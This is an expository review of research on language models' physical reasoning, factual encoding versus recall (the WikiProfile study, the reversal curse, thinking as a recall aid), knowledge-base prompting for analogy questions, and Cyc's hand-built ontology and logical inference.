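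The researchers tested the system on about 3,900 questions of 39 kinds, covering motion, friction, free fall, thrown objects, collisions and slopes. In a typical question, two balls of different mass fall from the same height without air resistance, and the model must say which lands first. The questions contain no numbers, so a model cannot answer them by putting values into a formula. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

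| System | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| GPT-3 with the simulation result | 51.9 | 84.2 |
| GPT-3 with a result for the wrong quantity | 30.4 | 54.3 |
| GPT-3 with a false result | 24.6 | 39.6 |
| InstructGPT alone | 50.3 | 68.6 |
| InstructGPT with the simulation result | 84.3 | 99.1 |

The simulator helped GPT-3 far more than other methods did. Worked examples with written-out reasoning raised its score to 42.8%, and combining the answers from several lines of reasoning raised it to 46.9%. A system that retrieved text from 75 gigabytes of documents scored only 8.5%, partly because the passages it found sometimes mentioned the right objects without answering the question. The retrieval system is a weak comparison, though, because its language model had only 0.4 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion.

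In many cases the hint states the answer, so the gain partly measures how well GPT-3 can copy an answer from its prompt. GPT-3 could not always do this. On free-fall questions without worked examples, it scored 22.2% without the hint and only 30.3% with it. A model that misses most questions even when given the answer must have some problem besides ignorance of physics. GPT-3's overall score of 24.0% is further evidence of this, because guessing among the three answers (the first object, the second or neither) would score about a third.

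InstructGPT's results more clearly separate difficulty following the task from difficulty with physics. Its extra training in following instructions probably added little physics, yet it did much better than GPT-3 without a simulator. But even with five worked examples, it answered only 47.6% of the free-fall questions correctly, and the hint raised this to 94.8%. The model could follow the task but still got the physics wrong, so the hint made up for a real weakness in physical reasoning.

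The test also made the translation step unusually easy. Liu, Wei and colleagues trained the translating model on 200,000 pairs of questions and scene descriptions, generated from templates for the same 39 kinds of question. They stress that the system works on scenes new to the main language model. By contrast, a version of Google's PaLM trained directly on motion questions scored 70% on those and 24% on questions about thrown objects. But the translating model had already been trained on every scene, so the comparison does not show that the whole system can handle unfamiliar situations.

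The gumball problem would be much harder for such a system. The translating model would need to describe string, tape and rubber bands, and something would have to propose a plan, since a simulator only works out a plan's outcome. A good simulation could show that GPT-3's halved tube moves no gumballs. But the system would have to try other plans to discover that the cane can pull the bowl closer, and Liu, Wei and colleagues did not test this kind of search.

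### Physical reasoning in newer models

More recent work has tried to make simulators easier for language models to use. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) builds on evidence that models reason better about events, such as collisions, than about raw simulation records. It uses learned code to find these events and passes them to the model. *PhysMind* (2026) rebuilds the scene in a video as an executable program.

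Without this kind of help, newer models still have trouble predicting what objects will do. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* reviews earlier tests and reports that models that reason well in language generally do not predict physical events reliably, and that models rarely come close to human performance. *PhysMind* includes results on Physion++, a video test in which the outcome depends on properties such as an object's mass, friction or bounciness. Qwen3-VL-235B, which Alibaba released in 2025, answered 48.96% of the questions correctly, the same as random guessing. Gemini 3 Flash scored 49.74% without seeing the videos.

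The test also scores videos in pairs, apparently giving credit only when both answers are right. Guessing scored 22.92% on this measure, Qwen3-VL 15.10% and Gemini without the videos 2.08%. A model without the videos will tend to give the same answer twice, so Gemini's score suggests that the correct answers within a pair usually differ. Qwen3-VL also scored below chance, probably because it often missed the physical difference between the two videos and gave the same answer for both.

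Physion++ does not show how well current models would do on a written problem like the gumball problem, because a model has to interpret the video before it can reason about it, and may fail at either step. Qwen3-VL was also not among the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models look better in Liu, Dubova and colleagues' experiment, where many of their product ideas described a physical mechanism. The ideas' lower feasibility ratings could reflect a remaining weakness in physical reasoning, but an idea can also be physically sound and too expensive or difficult to make.

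## Missing facts or failed recall: the WikiProfile study

GPT-3's trouble with the gumballs could mean that it lacked the physical facts or that it had them and did not use them. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, that separates these two faults, though for much simpler material. It asks about single facts from Wikipedia, such as who played bass in a Scottish band. Developers almost certainly train their models on Wikipedia, so each model has had a chance to learn these facts.

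### Ten questions about one fact

Most tests of factual knowledge have only one question per fact, so a wrong answer could mean either that the model lacks the fact or that it failed to recall it. WikiProfile has ten questions for each of its 2,150 facts. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money.

Two of the ten questions test encoding by giving the model the fact's original context. In one, the model must continue the start of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. The other gives the same passage followed by a question about the bassist, because models trained to answer questions do not always continue a text as expected.

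Four more questions test knowledge without providing the passage. Two ask who the bassist was, once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday wording. The other two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. The last four questions repeat these as multiple choice.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and used Google Search to find any with more than one right answer. If any question about a fact failed this check, the researchers dropped the fact. They then reviewed 237 facts with at least one question that all the strongest models had got wrong, and removed 43 as faulty.

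The researchers tested 13 models, from a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every question eight times with thinking, meaning that it wrote intermediate text first, and eight times without. This produced about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked each one as correct, incorrect, partly correct or impossible to judge, and the grade for a question counts only the first two:

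g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four answers of the other kinds give a grade of 0.75. A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, which it always answers without thinking. It knows a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions.

### Five profiles

These two rules sort facts into five profiles, which Calderon and colleagues illustrate with the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester.

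| Profile | Completes the passage about Oasis | Answers all four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

A model with a recall failure might correctly say where Oasis first played, but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. In the last profile, the model works out the venue without having stored it. It may reason that Oasis came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club in the 1990s, and that new bands often played there. Such educated guesses were rare in the results.

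The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for six of the models. It omits inference without encoding, which never exceeded 1% for these six.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
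| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. Missing knowledge therefore explains few of these models' errors.

The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions, since a model has to pass only one of two questions to encode a fact but all four to know it. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though the questions were equally hard. Real results are not independent in this way, but the stricter rule for knowing still widens the gap. GPT-5 knew about 65% of its encoded facts under that rule and 82.9% when only the two forward questions counted, so about half of its shortfall comes from the reversed questions.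 The passage could also help a model guess a fact it had not stored, although the researchers tried to choose facts that are hard to guess.

Calderon and colleagues also conclude that larger models store more facts without necessarily getting better at recalling them. Yet in their own data, the share of encoded facts that Gemma 3 models recalled directly rose from 6% in the smallest model to 47% in the largest. Recall failures also rose with size, but a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and the smallest model had encoded very few. Greater size seems to have improved both encoding and recall, though recall still lagged behind.

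### Rare facts

Language models do worst on facts that few people write about, and researchers used to see this as a problem of memory. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. To check that the documents caused the difference, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. By extending the trend for BLOOM, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people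 on rare facts.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, reached a similar view with 14,000 questions made from Wikidata triples. They measured a subject's popularity by visits to its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 20 billion parameters scored 16%, and text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, scored only 19%. Larger models improved mostly on popular facts.

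Both studies asked for answers without any supporting text, so neither could distinguish a fact the model had never stored from one it failed to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with those from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. The difference in recall was about four times the difference in encoding.

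The earlier researchers may still have been right about the models they tested. Small current models, such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, still encode far fewer rare facts than popular ones, and nobody has run GPT-3 on WikiProfile. The rare facts in WikiProfile are also not especially obscure, because each appears in the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article.

### Reversed questions

A model can also learn a fact in one direction and fail to produce it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, these models, when given the description, were no more likely to produce the right name than a random name.

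The effect is milder for the real facts in WikiProfile, which models may have read in both directions. GPT-5 knew 82.9% of its encoded facts on forward questions and 74% on reversed ones. In the multiple-choice version, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

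Multiple choice is weak evidence for that, because the options contain the name the model would otherwise have to produce. A model that can recall Bobby Paterson from Love and Money, but not the reverse, can still check each band listed and pick the right one. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) give another reason for doubt in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. In models whose training had reduced the reversal curse, they found internal evidence suggesting that the models stored the two directions as separate entries. The models answered reversed questions well only if their training had explicitly made them predict the name being asked for. Some failures on reversed questions may therefore be missing entries after all.

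The reversal curse is not a fixed limit of autoregressive language models. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50% by changing only the training data (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*).

### Recognising a fact before producing it

Models are often better at judging whether a statement is true than at producing the fact themselves. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how it develops. They invented 150 facts, including that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact, then asked the models to state the facts and to judge proposed answers.

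The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. At some points they recognised facts at rates well above chance while producing almost none. Further training on the same facts usually closed the gap. When the researchers instead continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

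These results make it harder to distinguish a missing fact from a failure to recall one. Calderon and colleagues recommend more training data or larger models for encoding failures, and better later training or more thinking for recall failures. But in Davidson and colleagues' experiment, when a model could recognise a fact but not produce it, more exposure to the fact was often enough to fix the problem. Some of WikiProfile's recall failures may also come from weakly learned facts. This would partly support Kandpal and colleagues' older explanation, since rare facts appear only a few times in a model's training data.

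The gap also appears in recent commercial models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about basketball games from around 2013. It gave the correct score half the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable, because a random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on an exact score. More reasoning barely changed how often the models produced the right answer, which seems to conflict with the WikiProfile results on thinking. This may be because Davidson and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning, whereas Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking. A basketball score may also have few related facts to help a model recall it.

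### How thinking and cues help recall

By thinking, models trained to think before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the difference between forward and reversed questions from nine points to two.

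It is not obvious why thinking helps with a question such as where a band first played, which requires no reasoning. In models trained to think, it made at least one of eight answers more likely to be right, and it also made the models give the correct answer more consistently. Calderon and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that thinking helps these models only by making their answers more varied. The Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and thought only because they were prompted to, became more likely to get at least one answer right but less consistent.

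In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two ways in which thinking helps. First, the extra text helps regardless of what it says, apparently because it gives the model room for more computation before it answers. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of difficult questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking.

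The second is that the model writes down related facts, which then act as cues. With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. When the researchers turned thinking off again and put facts from that list in the prompt, leaving out the statement that gave the answer, the model still named the right king. When they used meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

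Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a much smaller cue by giving 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and letting them complete it. Even with one-token answers excluded, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Giving the models a random first token instead made results worse.

A cue like this also gives away information, so someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P may guess Paris without knowing it. To test for this, Sok and colleagues gave four of the models both the correct start and a wrong start that fit the same kind of answer and had about the same probability under the model. The models continued the correct start with more confidence in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This suggests that the models often had some knowledge of the answer,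 but the difference is modest enough that guessing probably explains part of the gain.

### What WikiProfile leaves untested

The results apply to short facts that someone considered worth putting in an encyclopedia. A model could encode nearly all of WikiProfile and still lack commonsense knowledge, such as obvious facts about string and rubber bands. Some questions involve both a rare subject and common sense. *CoLoTa* (2025) introduces a dataset of such questions and notes that earlier studies of rare knowledge had tested only memory for facts. WikiProfile also does not cover the methods of a field, longer chains of cause and effect, or a company's private records, which models have probably never seen.

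WikiProfile also does not measure depth of writing. Its questions specify which fact to recall, whereas a model writing an analogy must decide which facts would be useful. For example, a request to explain the atom does not mention the force that keeps planets in orbit. Recall may well be harder in such a task, but a benchmark of short answers cannot measure how much harder. Its results weaken the claim that a recent model's shallow analogy must come from missing facts, but they do not show that failed recall is the cause.

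The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.4 and the Gemini 3 family, already have successors. Those successors have probably encoded at least as many Wikipedia facts, but these experiments don't show whether their recall has improved, or by how much.

### What a knowledge base could add

An outside knowledge base could help in two ways, by supplying a fact that the model lacks or by cueing the model to recall one it has already encoded. For Wikipedia facts and a model like Gemini 3 Pro, there are far more chances to help in the second way. Gemini 3 Pro had not encoded about 2% of the facts, and it had encoded another 26% but could not recall them directly.

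A knowledge base must contain a missing fact to supply it, but it may need only related facts to help a model recall one it already knows, as when facts about the earlier kings of Nepal helped Gemini 2.5 Flash recall the tenth. A knowledge base with gaps could therefore still be useful. However, the model produced those facts in its own thinking, so they may have suited it better than facts that a search program would choose.

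Cues can also mislead. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote while thinking, and found that its final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all of those facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. Difficult questions lead to more false facts, which explains some of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Retrieved text carries a similar risk. Mallen and colleagues found that Wikipedia passages helped a 2.7-billion-parameter model beat unaided GPT-3 on the least popular questions, but sometimes caused large models to give wrong answers to popular questions that they could have answered alone.

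Thinking can help a model recall facts that a knowledge base would otherwise supply. GPT-5 failed to meet the standard for knowing a fact in about 38% of cases without thinking and about 16% with it. Researchers who test a knowledge base on a model with thinking turned off could therefore attribute to the knowledge base many answers that the model could have reached by thinking.

Thinking cannot help with private records or recent events, so the knowledge base has to supply those facts. It also has to be up to date, because the model may not detect an outdated entry. Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed fact, and the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct.

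## Adding knowledge-base facts to analogy questions

Ding and colleagues asked what analogies a language model might produce if it could draw on structured knowledge. *KnowledgePrompts* (Wijesiriwardene, Wickramarachchi and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this idea on 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives a pair of words, such as oxygen and gas, and the model must choose which of several other pairs has the same relation. With facts from three knowledge bases added to the prompt, seven of nine models did worse than with no facts.

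### How the facts reached the prompt

About 14,000 of the questions came from AnalogyKB, a large collection of word pairs taken from Wikidata and ConceptNet. The rest came from older tests, including the SAT, a US college admission exam. The questions cover 236 relations, most commonly "part of". Nearly all the questions have five choices, so guessing would score about 20%.

For each word pair in the question and the choices, a program searched for paths connecting the two words. In WordNet, it took the shortest path. It limited paths to three links in ConceptNet and two in Wikidata, because longer paths brought in too much irrelevant material. ConceptNet and Wikidata often returned several paths, so the program kept only one from each to limit the prompt's length. In one version of the prompt, it picked this path at random. In another, it rewrote the paths as sentences and kept the one closest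 in meaning to a sentence such as "oxygen is semantically related to gas".

The table shows how the question about oxygen and gas would look in all six types of prompt. The choices are cobra and venom; doctor and hospital; aluminium and metal; and airplane and cloud. Aluminium and metal is correct because aluminium is a type of metal, just as oxygen is a type of gas. Each score is the percentage of all the questions that a model answered correctly. The models are OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and FlanT5, an open model with 11 billion parameters.

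| Prompt | What the model receives | GPT-3.5-Turbo | FlanT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added knowledge | The question, the choices and an instruction to answer only with a number | 45.70 | 36.47 |
| One solved example | The same, after a similar question with its answer | 31.79 | 40.09 |
| Five solved examples | The same, after five similar questions with their answers | 41.21 | 38.07 |
| Facts picked at random | The question and choices, with up to three paths for each pair of words | 38.29 | 14.43 |
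| Facts picked by similarity | The same, but with the ConceptNet and Wikidata paths closest in meaning to the pair | 38.79 | 14.62 |
| Relation named | The question and choices, with a statement that oxygen and gas share the relation "type of" and that the correct pair should too | 55.25 | 44.26 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest score in the study, 55.25%. Four of the nine models did best when the prompt named the relation, and none did best when it included the facts. Only Falcon gained noticeably from the facts, and by less than one point.

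### Why the added facts did not help

The paper prints a complete prompt for a different question, about lens and glass. The correct answer is sweater and wool, because a lens is made of glass and a sweater is made of wool. None of the added paths includes the fact that a lens is made of glass. One links glass to a device, then to a camera, then to a lens. In the WordNet path, "glass" means a container. For sweater and wool, the prompt includes the fact that coats are made of wool, and then connects wool to sweaters through warmth.

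Some of the statements are also false. The program seems to have written links in the direction it followed them, even when the original fact runs the other way. For the wrong choice, saw and wood, the prompt therefore contains "wood made of house, house made of metal, metal made of saw". A model searching for the relation "made of" would find it three times here and only once under the correct choice. The WordNet path for the same two words goes from power tools to instruments to woodwinds. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that the experiment tested a poor way of fetching and writing facts as much as the facts themselves.

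Selecting paths by similarity could not solve this problem, because a path can be close in meaning to "lens" and "glass" without containing the relevant relation. Compared with random selection, it changed no model's score by more than 1.32 points. Yet the knowledge bases probably contained the right relation in most cases, since the 14,000 questions from AnalogyKB were derived from ConceptNet and Wikidata. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues note that a path sometimes contained the exact relation, but they did not analyse those questions separately.

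Prompt length does not explain the losses. Prompts with facts averaged 283 tokens and those with one solved example averaged 272, yet FlanT5 scored 14.62% with similarity-filtered facts and 40.09% with the example. The solved example, however, lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score more than the facts did. That model may have been sensitive to almost any addition to its prompt, so its loss is weaker evidence against facts in particular.

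The added facts probably lowered scores partly by disrupting the format of the answers. Guessing a number at random would score about 20%, and FlanT5 scored less than that with facts. GPT-2 fell to 6.17%, and CodeT5, a small model for program code, scored zero with five solved examples. The researchers counted an answer only if it matched the correct number exactly, so these models probably often wrote something other than a number.

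More facts could also be worse than fewer. All three knowledge bases had a path for 2,995 of the questions. On these, FlanT5 scored 30.70% with WordNet alone, 28.15% with ConceptNet alone, 19.63% with Wikidata alone and 12.19% with all three. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored between 7% and 8% on the same questions, whichever source the facts came from. To reach its overall score of 38.79%, it must have got about 47% of the other questions right, close to its overall score without facts. This is consistent with the facts doing the most harm where the prompt contained the most of them. But the researchers did not report scores without facts for these 2,995 questions, so the questions may have been harder to begin with.

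### What naming the relation gives away

To answer the question about oxygen and gas, a model has to work out how the two words are related and then find another pair related in the same way. The prompt that names the relation removes the first step. For the questions from AnalogyKB, it also uses the label the researchers used to decide which choice was correct, so it reveals part of the answer key. For the roughly 1,000 questions from older tests, two researchers had to identify the relation by hand. The gain of almost ten points for GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore shows that a good hint helps, but not that a knowledge base could supply one for a new question.

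Even with this hint, GPT-3.5-Turbo got nearly half the questions wrong. It scored 53.21% when the relation was "producer" but only 27.18% when it was "part of". This may be partly because some choices marked wrong were defensible. A kitchen is both part of a house and located in it, but the researchers treated pairs with different labels as having different relations.

*The Curious Case of Analogies* gives clearer evidence that a model can state the relevant facts and still fail an analogy question. The study also took pairs from AnalogyKB, but it checked whether each model could state the facts involved, such as who wrote *Persuasion* and who wrote *1984*. It then dropped questions that a model could answer without the first pair. For example, a model that completed "1984 is to" with "George Orwell" did not need the analogy with Jane Austen. From the remaining questions, the study collected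 500 wrong answers for each of three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers corrected many of these errors without adding any facts about the answer. For three of the relations, they replaced the first pair with one that had the same relation and came from a question the model had answered correctly. This fixed between 32% and 38% of the errors, which suggests that the model had failed to extract the relation from the original pair. For the remaining errors, they copied the model's internal representation of "Jane Austen", or the equivalent word in other questions, to the position of the word "as". This fixed another 26% to 38%, apparently because it helped the model apply the relation to the second pair. The second range is somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the combination of layers that worked best. Together, the two changes corrected at least half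 of the errors, all of which were on questions that had passed the check for knowledge.

### A knowledge graph as training data

A knowledge graph can also help before a model receives any question, by supplying examples from which it can learn to make analogies. *ANALOGYKB* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of more than a million word pairs built for this purpose. Any two pairs with the same relation in a knowledge graph form a simple analogy, such as "up is to down as high is to low".

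The researchers also wanted analogies between relations that are similar but not identical. For example, a chief executive and a head of state both lead an organisation, so Tim Cook is to Apple as Joe Biden, then president, was to the United States. They had InstructGPT propose such pairs of relations, but only 97 of its 284 proposals were correct. They kept a proposal only if the model had matched each relation with the other and could name a wider relation that covered both. This left 103 pairs, including all 97 correct ones, and two people corrected the remaining mistakes. Checking was needed because about 63% of a sample of unchecked examples were not analogies.

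Yuan and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large, a small language model from 2019, on 10,000 questions made from AnalogyKB before training it on the material for each of six analogy tests. Its average score on the tests rose from 59.92% to 77.44%, compared with 78.87% for people. On one set of school questions, its score rose from 46.05% to 87.28%. Training on unchecked examples instead lowered the average slightly, from 59.92% to 58.08%.

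Training on correct examples most likely produced this gain by teaching RoBERTa-Large to compare relations. Examples with similar but not identical relations were especially useful, since leaving them out reduced the average to about 72%. Learning new facts probably does not explain most of the gain, because ERNIE and LUKE, two models with extra knowledge about people, places and other entities, averaged only about 52%, less than RoBERTa-Large without AnalogyKB. Practice with the question format does not explain it either. When the researchers trained RoBERTa-Large on 10,000 questions with randomly chosen answers, its average fell to about 30%.

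AnalogyKB also helped larger models without further training. For each unfinished analogy, the researchers added the eight most similar analogies from the collection to the prompt as examples. The model had to write the missing word instead of choosing from a list. With these examples, ChatGPT's score on SAT analogies rose from 78% to 91%, compared with 80% using examples written by people. InstructGPT's score on the same questions rose from 60% to 85%. These scores come from 100 questions, and people judged the answers.

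This method and the one in *KnowledgePrompts* put material from ConceptNet and Wikidata in prompts, but with opposite results. Yuan and colleagues gave the models complete analogies, which showed them what to do, whereas Wijesiriwardene and colleagues gave them chains of links and left them to find the relevant relation. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo's results on the multiple-choice questions show that solved examples do not always help.

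AnalogyKB is less suited to the explanatory analogies that interested Ding and colleagues, because it stores only separate pairs and contains few scientific analogies. Yuan and colleagues point out that comparing an eye with a camera involves several relations at once. The pupil corresponds to the aperture because both let in light, and the eye's dark inner layer corresponds to the camera's black paint because both absorb stray light. AnalogyKB's examples raised InstructGPT's accuracy on a set of scientific and metaphorical analogies, but only from 3.32% to 15.30%.

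### An ontology as a filter

A program can also use a knowledge base to check the analogies it produces. *Analogy and Deduction for Knowledge Discovery* (2004) describes a system that generates hypotheses by looking for similarities between situations, then uses deduction to discard those that are clearly false or absurd because they conflict with common sense or domain knowledge. The system stores this knowledge in a set of ontologies. The paper reports only preliminary experiments with the method.

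Suppose such a system compared the atom with the solar system and inferred that the nucleus is hot because the sun is. If its ontology contained the rule that only large collections of particles have a temperature, the system could reject that conclusion. With this design, nobody has to guess in advance which facts will help generate a good analogy, and irrelevant facts cannot affect the language model's output because they never enter its prompt. However, the filter depends on someone having written the right rule, and it cannot make a shallow analogy deeper. A comparison based only on a centre with smaller things around it would pass because it breaks no rule.

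### Newer models and questions with several good answers

The models in *KnowledgePrompts* are now very old. The strongest was GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the other eight had 11 billion parameters or fewer. The paper also tested only one wording for each type of prompt, although it acknowledges that small changes in wording can change the results considerably.

Larger models soon needed no added facts to answer ordinary analogy questions. *From Prototypical to Relational* (Das and Balke, 2025) tested several models on the 374 SAT questions, and GPT-4 scored far above the human average of 57%. The questions are old and widely available, so some may have been in GPT-4's training data.

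Das and Balke then made 1,210 harder questions in which all four choices are reasonable. One asks which pair is most like Washington and the United States. The choices are Seoul and South Korea, Moroni and Comoros, Kingstown and Saint Vincent, and Ottawa and Canada, all of them capitals with their countries. To decide on an answer, the researchers had GPT-4.1 list the relations between the words in each pair, using Wikipedia sentences that mention both. The average was between five and six relations per pair. GPT-4.1 also judged which relations mattered most to each pair, and its judgements agreed fairly well with those of seven experts on a sample of 12 pairs. The researchers could then score each choice by its overlap with the pair in the question:

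overlap = Σ s(r) × t(r)

Here s(r) is the importance of relation r to the pair in the question, t(r) is its importance to the choice, and the sum runs over the relations the two share. For Washington, the choice with the greatest overlap was Seoul. GPT-4.1 chose Ottawa instead. Ottawa was also the most typical example of a capital by a separate measure based on word embeddings, which represent meanings as lists of numbers.

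Across all questions, GPT-4.1 agreed with the overlap measure 29.61% of the time and with the typicality measure 41.60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Das and Balke conclude that models rely on familiar examples and surface similarity more than on detailed comparison of relations. The models' explanations support this to some extent, since they often left out the relations that should have decided the answer.

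The low agreement with the overlap measure is harder to interpret. Every shared relation raises a choice's score, but a relation that only one of the pairs has does not lower it. Seoul is both the capital and the largest city of its country. Washington and Ottawa are capitals but not the largest cities of theirs, so there is a good case for GPT-4.1's answer. An answer that differs from the measure's is not necessarily a worse analogy.

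Das and Balke also tried adding knowledge to the prompt. They listed the main relations of the pair in the question and told the model to work out the relations of each choice and compare them. This resembles naming the relation more than adding paths. With this prompt, 14 of the 15 models agreed more often with the overlap measure, but average agreement rose only from 19.3% to 24.4%, still slightly below chance. GPT-4.1 gained 1.3 points. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was the only model to do worse, losing 3.5 points.

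Liu, Marjieh and colleagues ran the most recent test of similar material, giving word puzzles to GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and four other models. Their prompts contained no added knowledge, so the results cannot show whether facts would help these models. Some differences between the models' and people's answers came from reading a relation in different ways. Asked to complete "diary is to person as biography is to", people answered "author" and the models answered "subject". A person writes a diary and is also its subject, and raters did not consistently prefer either kind of reading. A knowledge graph could list both relations without indicating which one to use.

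## Cyc: a hand-built ontology with logical inference

In *KnowledgePrompts*, language models received chains of facts and had to work out the implications themselves. Cyc, a knowledge base that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense, has programs that draw conclusions from its contents. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explained how Cyc works and proposed joining it to language models.

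### Assertions, contexts and defaults

Staff at Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, write each piece of knowledge as an assertion in a formal language called CycL. To find out what to write, they study sentences that rely on a reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is replaced with "roof", "its" refers to the barn. The staff then record that horses have heads and barns do not, and look for the most general version that is still normally true, such as "animals have heads".

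Stating that the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing are all distinct would take about 100 million rules, such as "no moose is a mouse". Cyc's staff avoided this work by using the biological classification of species and adding a single general rule to assume that two groups share no members unless one contains the other.

CycL can express more than triples can. It distinguishes "every Swede has a king", where all Swedes share one king, from "every Swede has a mother", where they do not share one mother. It also allows statements about other statements, which a list of triples lacks. In simplified notation, the causal link that gives the analogy between the solar system and the atom its depth would be:

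causes(attracts(sun, planet), orbits(planet, sun))

Every assertion in Cyc belongs to a context, which Cyc's staff call a microtheory. Contexts let Cyc return several Jedi for a query about Star Wars and none for the same query about the real world, without contradiction. They also keep assertions short, because those in the context for 2023 don't each have to include the year. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts.

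Most assertions in Cyc are true only by default, so Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer and generally prefers the more specific arguments. For example, if most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc would conclude that Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, probably speaks Basque.

### From a first step to a smile

Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. The question is whether the person is smiling. Cyc needs the description of the scene and a few everyday rules, one of which says that people love their children:

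(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

Here ∀ stands for "for every", ∧ for "and", and ⇒ for "implies". The other rules lead from there to the smile.

| Conclusion | Rules behind it |
|---|---|
| The person loves the girl | A daughter is a child, and people love their children |
| The person knows that she has taken her first step | Someone who sees an event knows who did what |
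| She has achieved something significant | A first step is a significant achievement |
| The person is happy | People are happy to learn that someone they love has achieved something significant |
| The person is smiling | People smile when something makes them happy |

The program proves this by contradiction. It assumes that the person is not smiling and combines statements two at a time until it derives both a statement and its opposite, so the assumption must be false. When asked why it reached this conclusion, Cyc gives the chain of steps.

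The logic is valid, but the rules have exceptions, so the conclusion is likely rather than certain. If each of the six rules held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 74% of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of inference can go wrong in this way, and suggest distrusting a conclusion that people have hardly ever written down.

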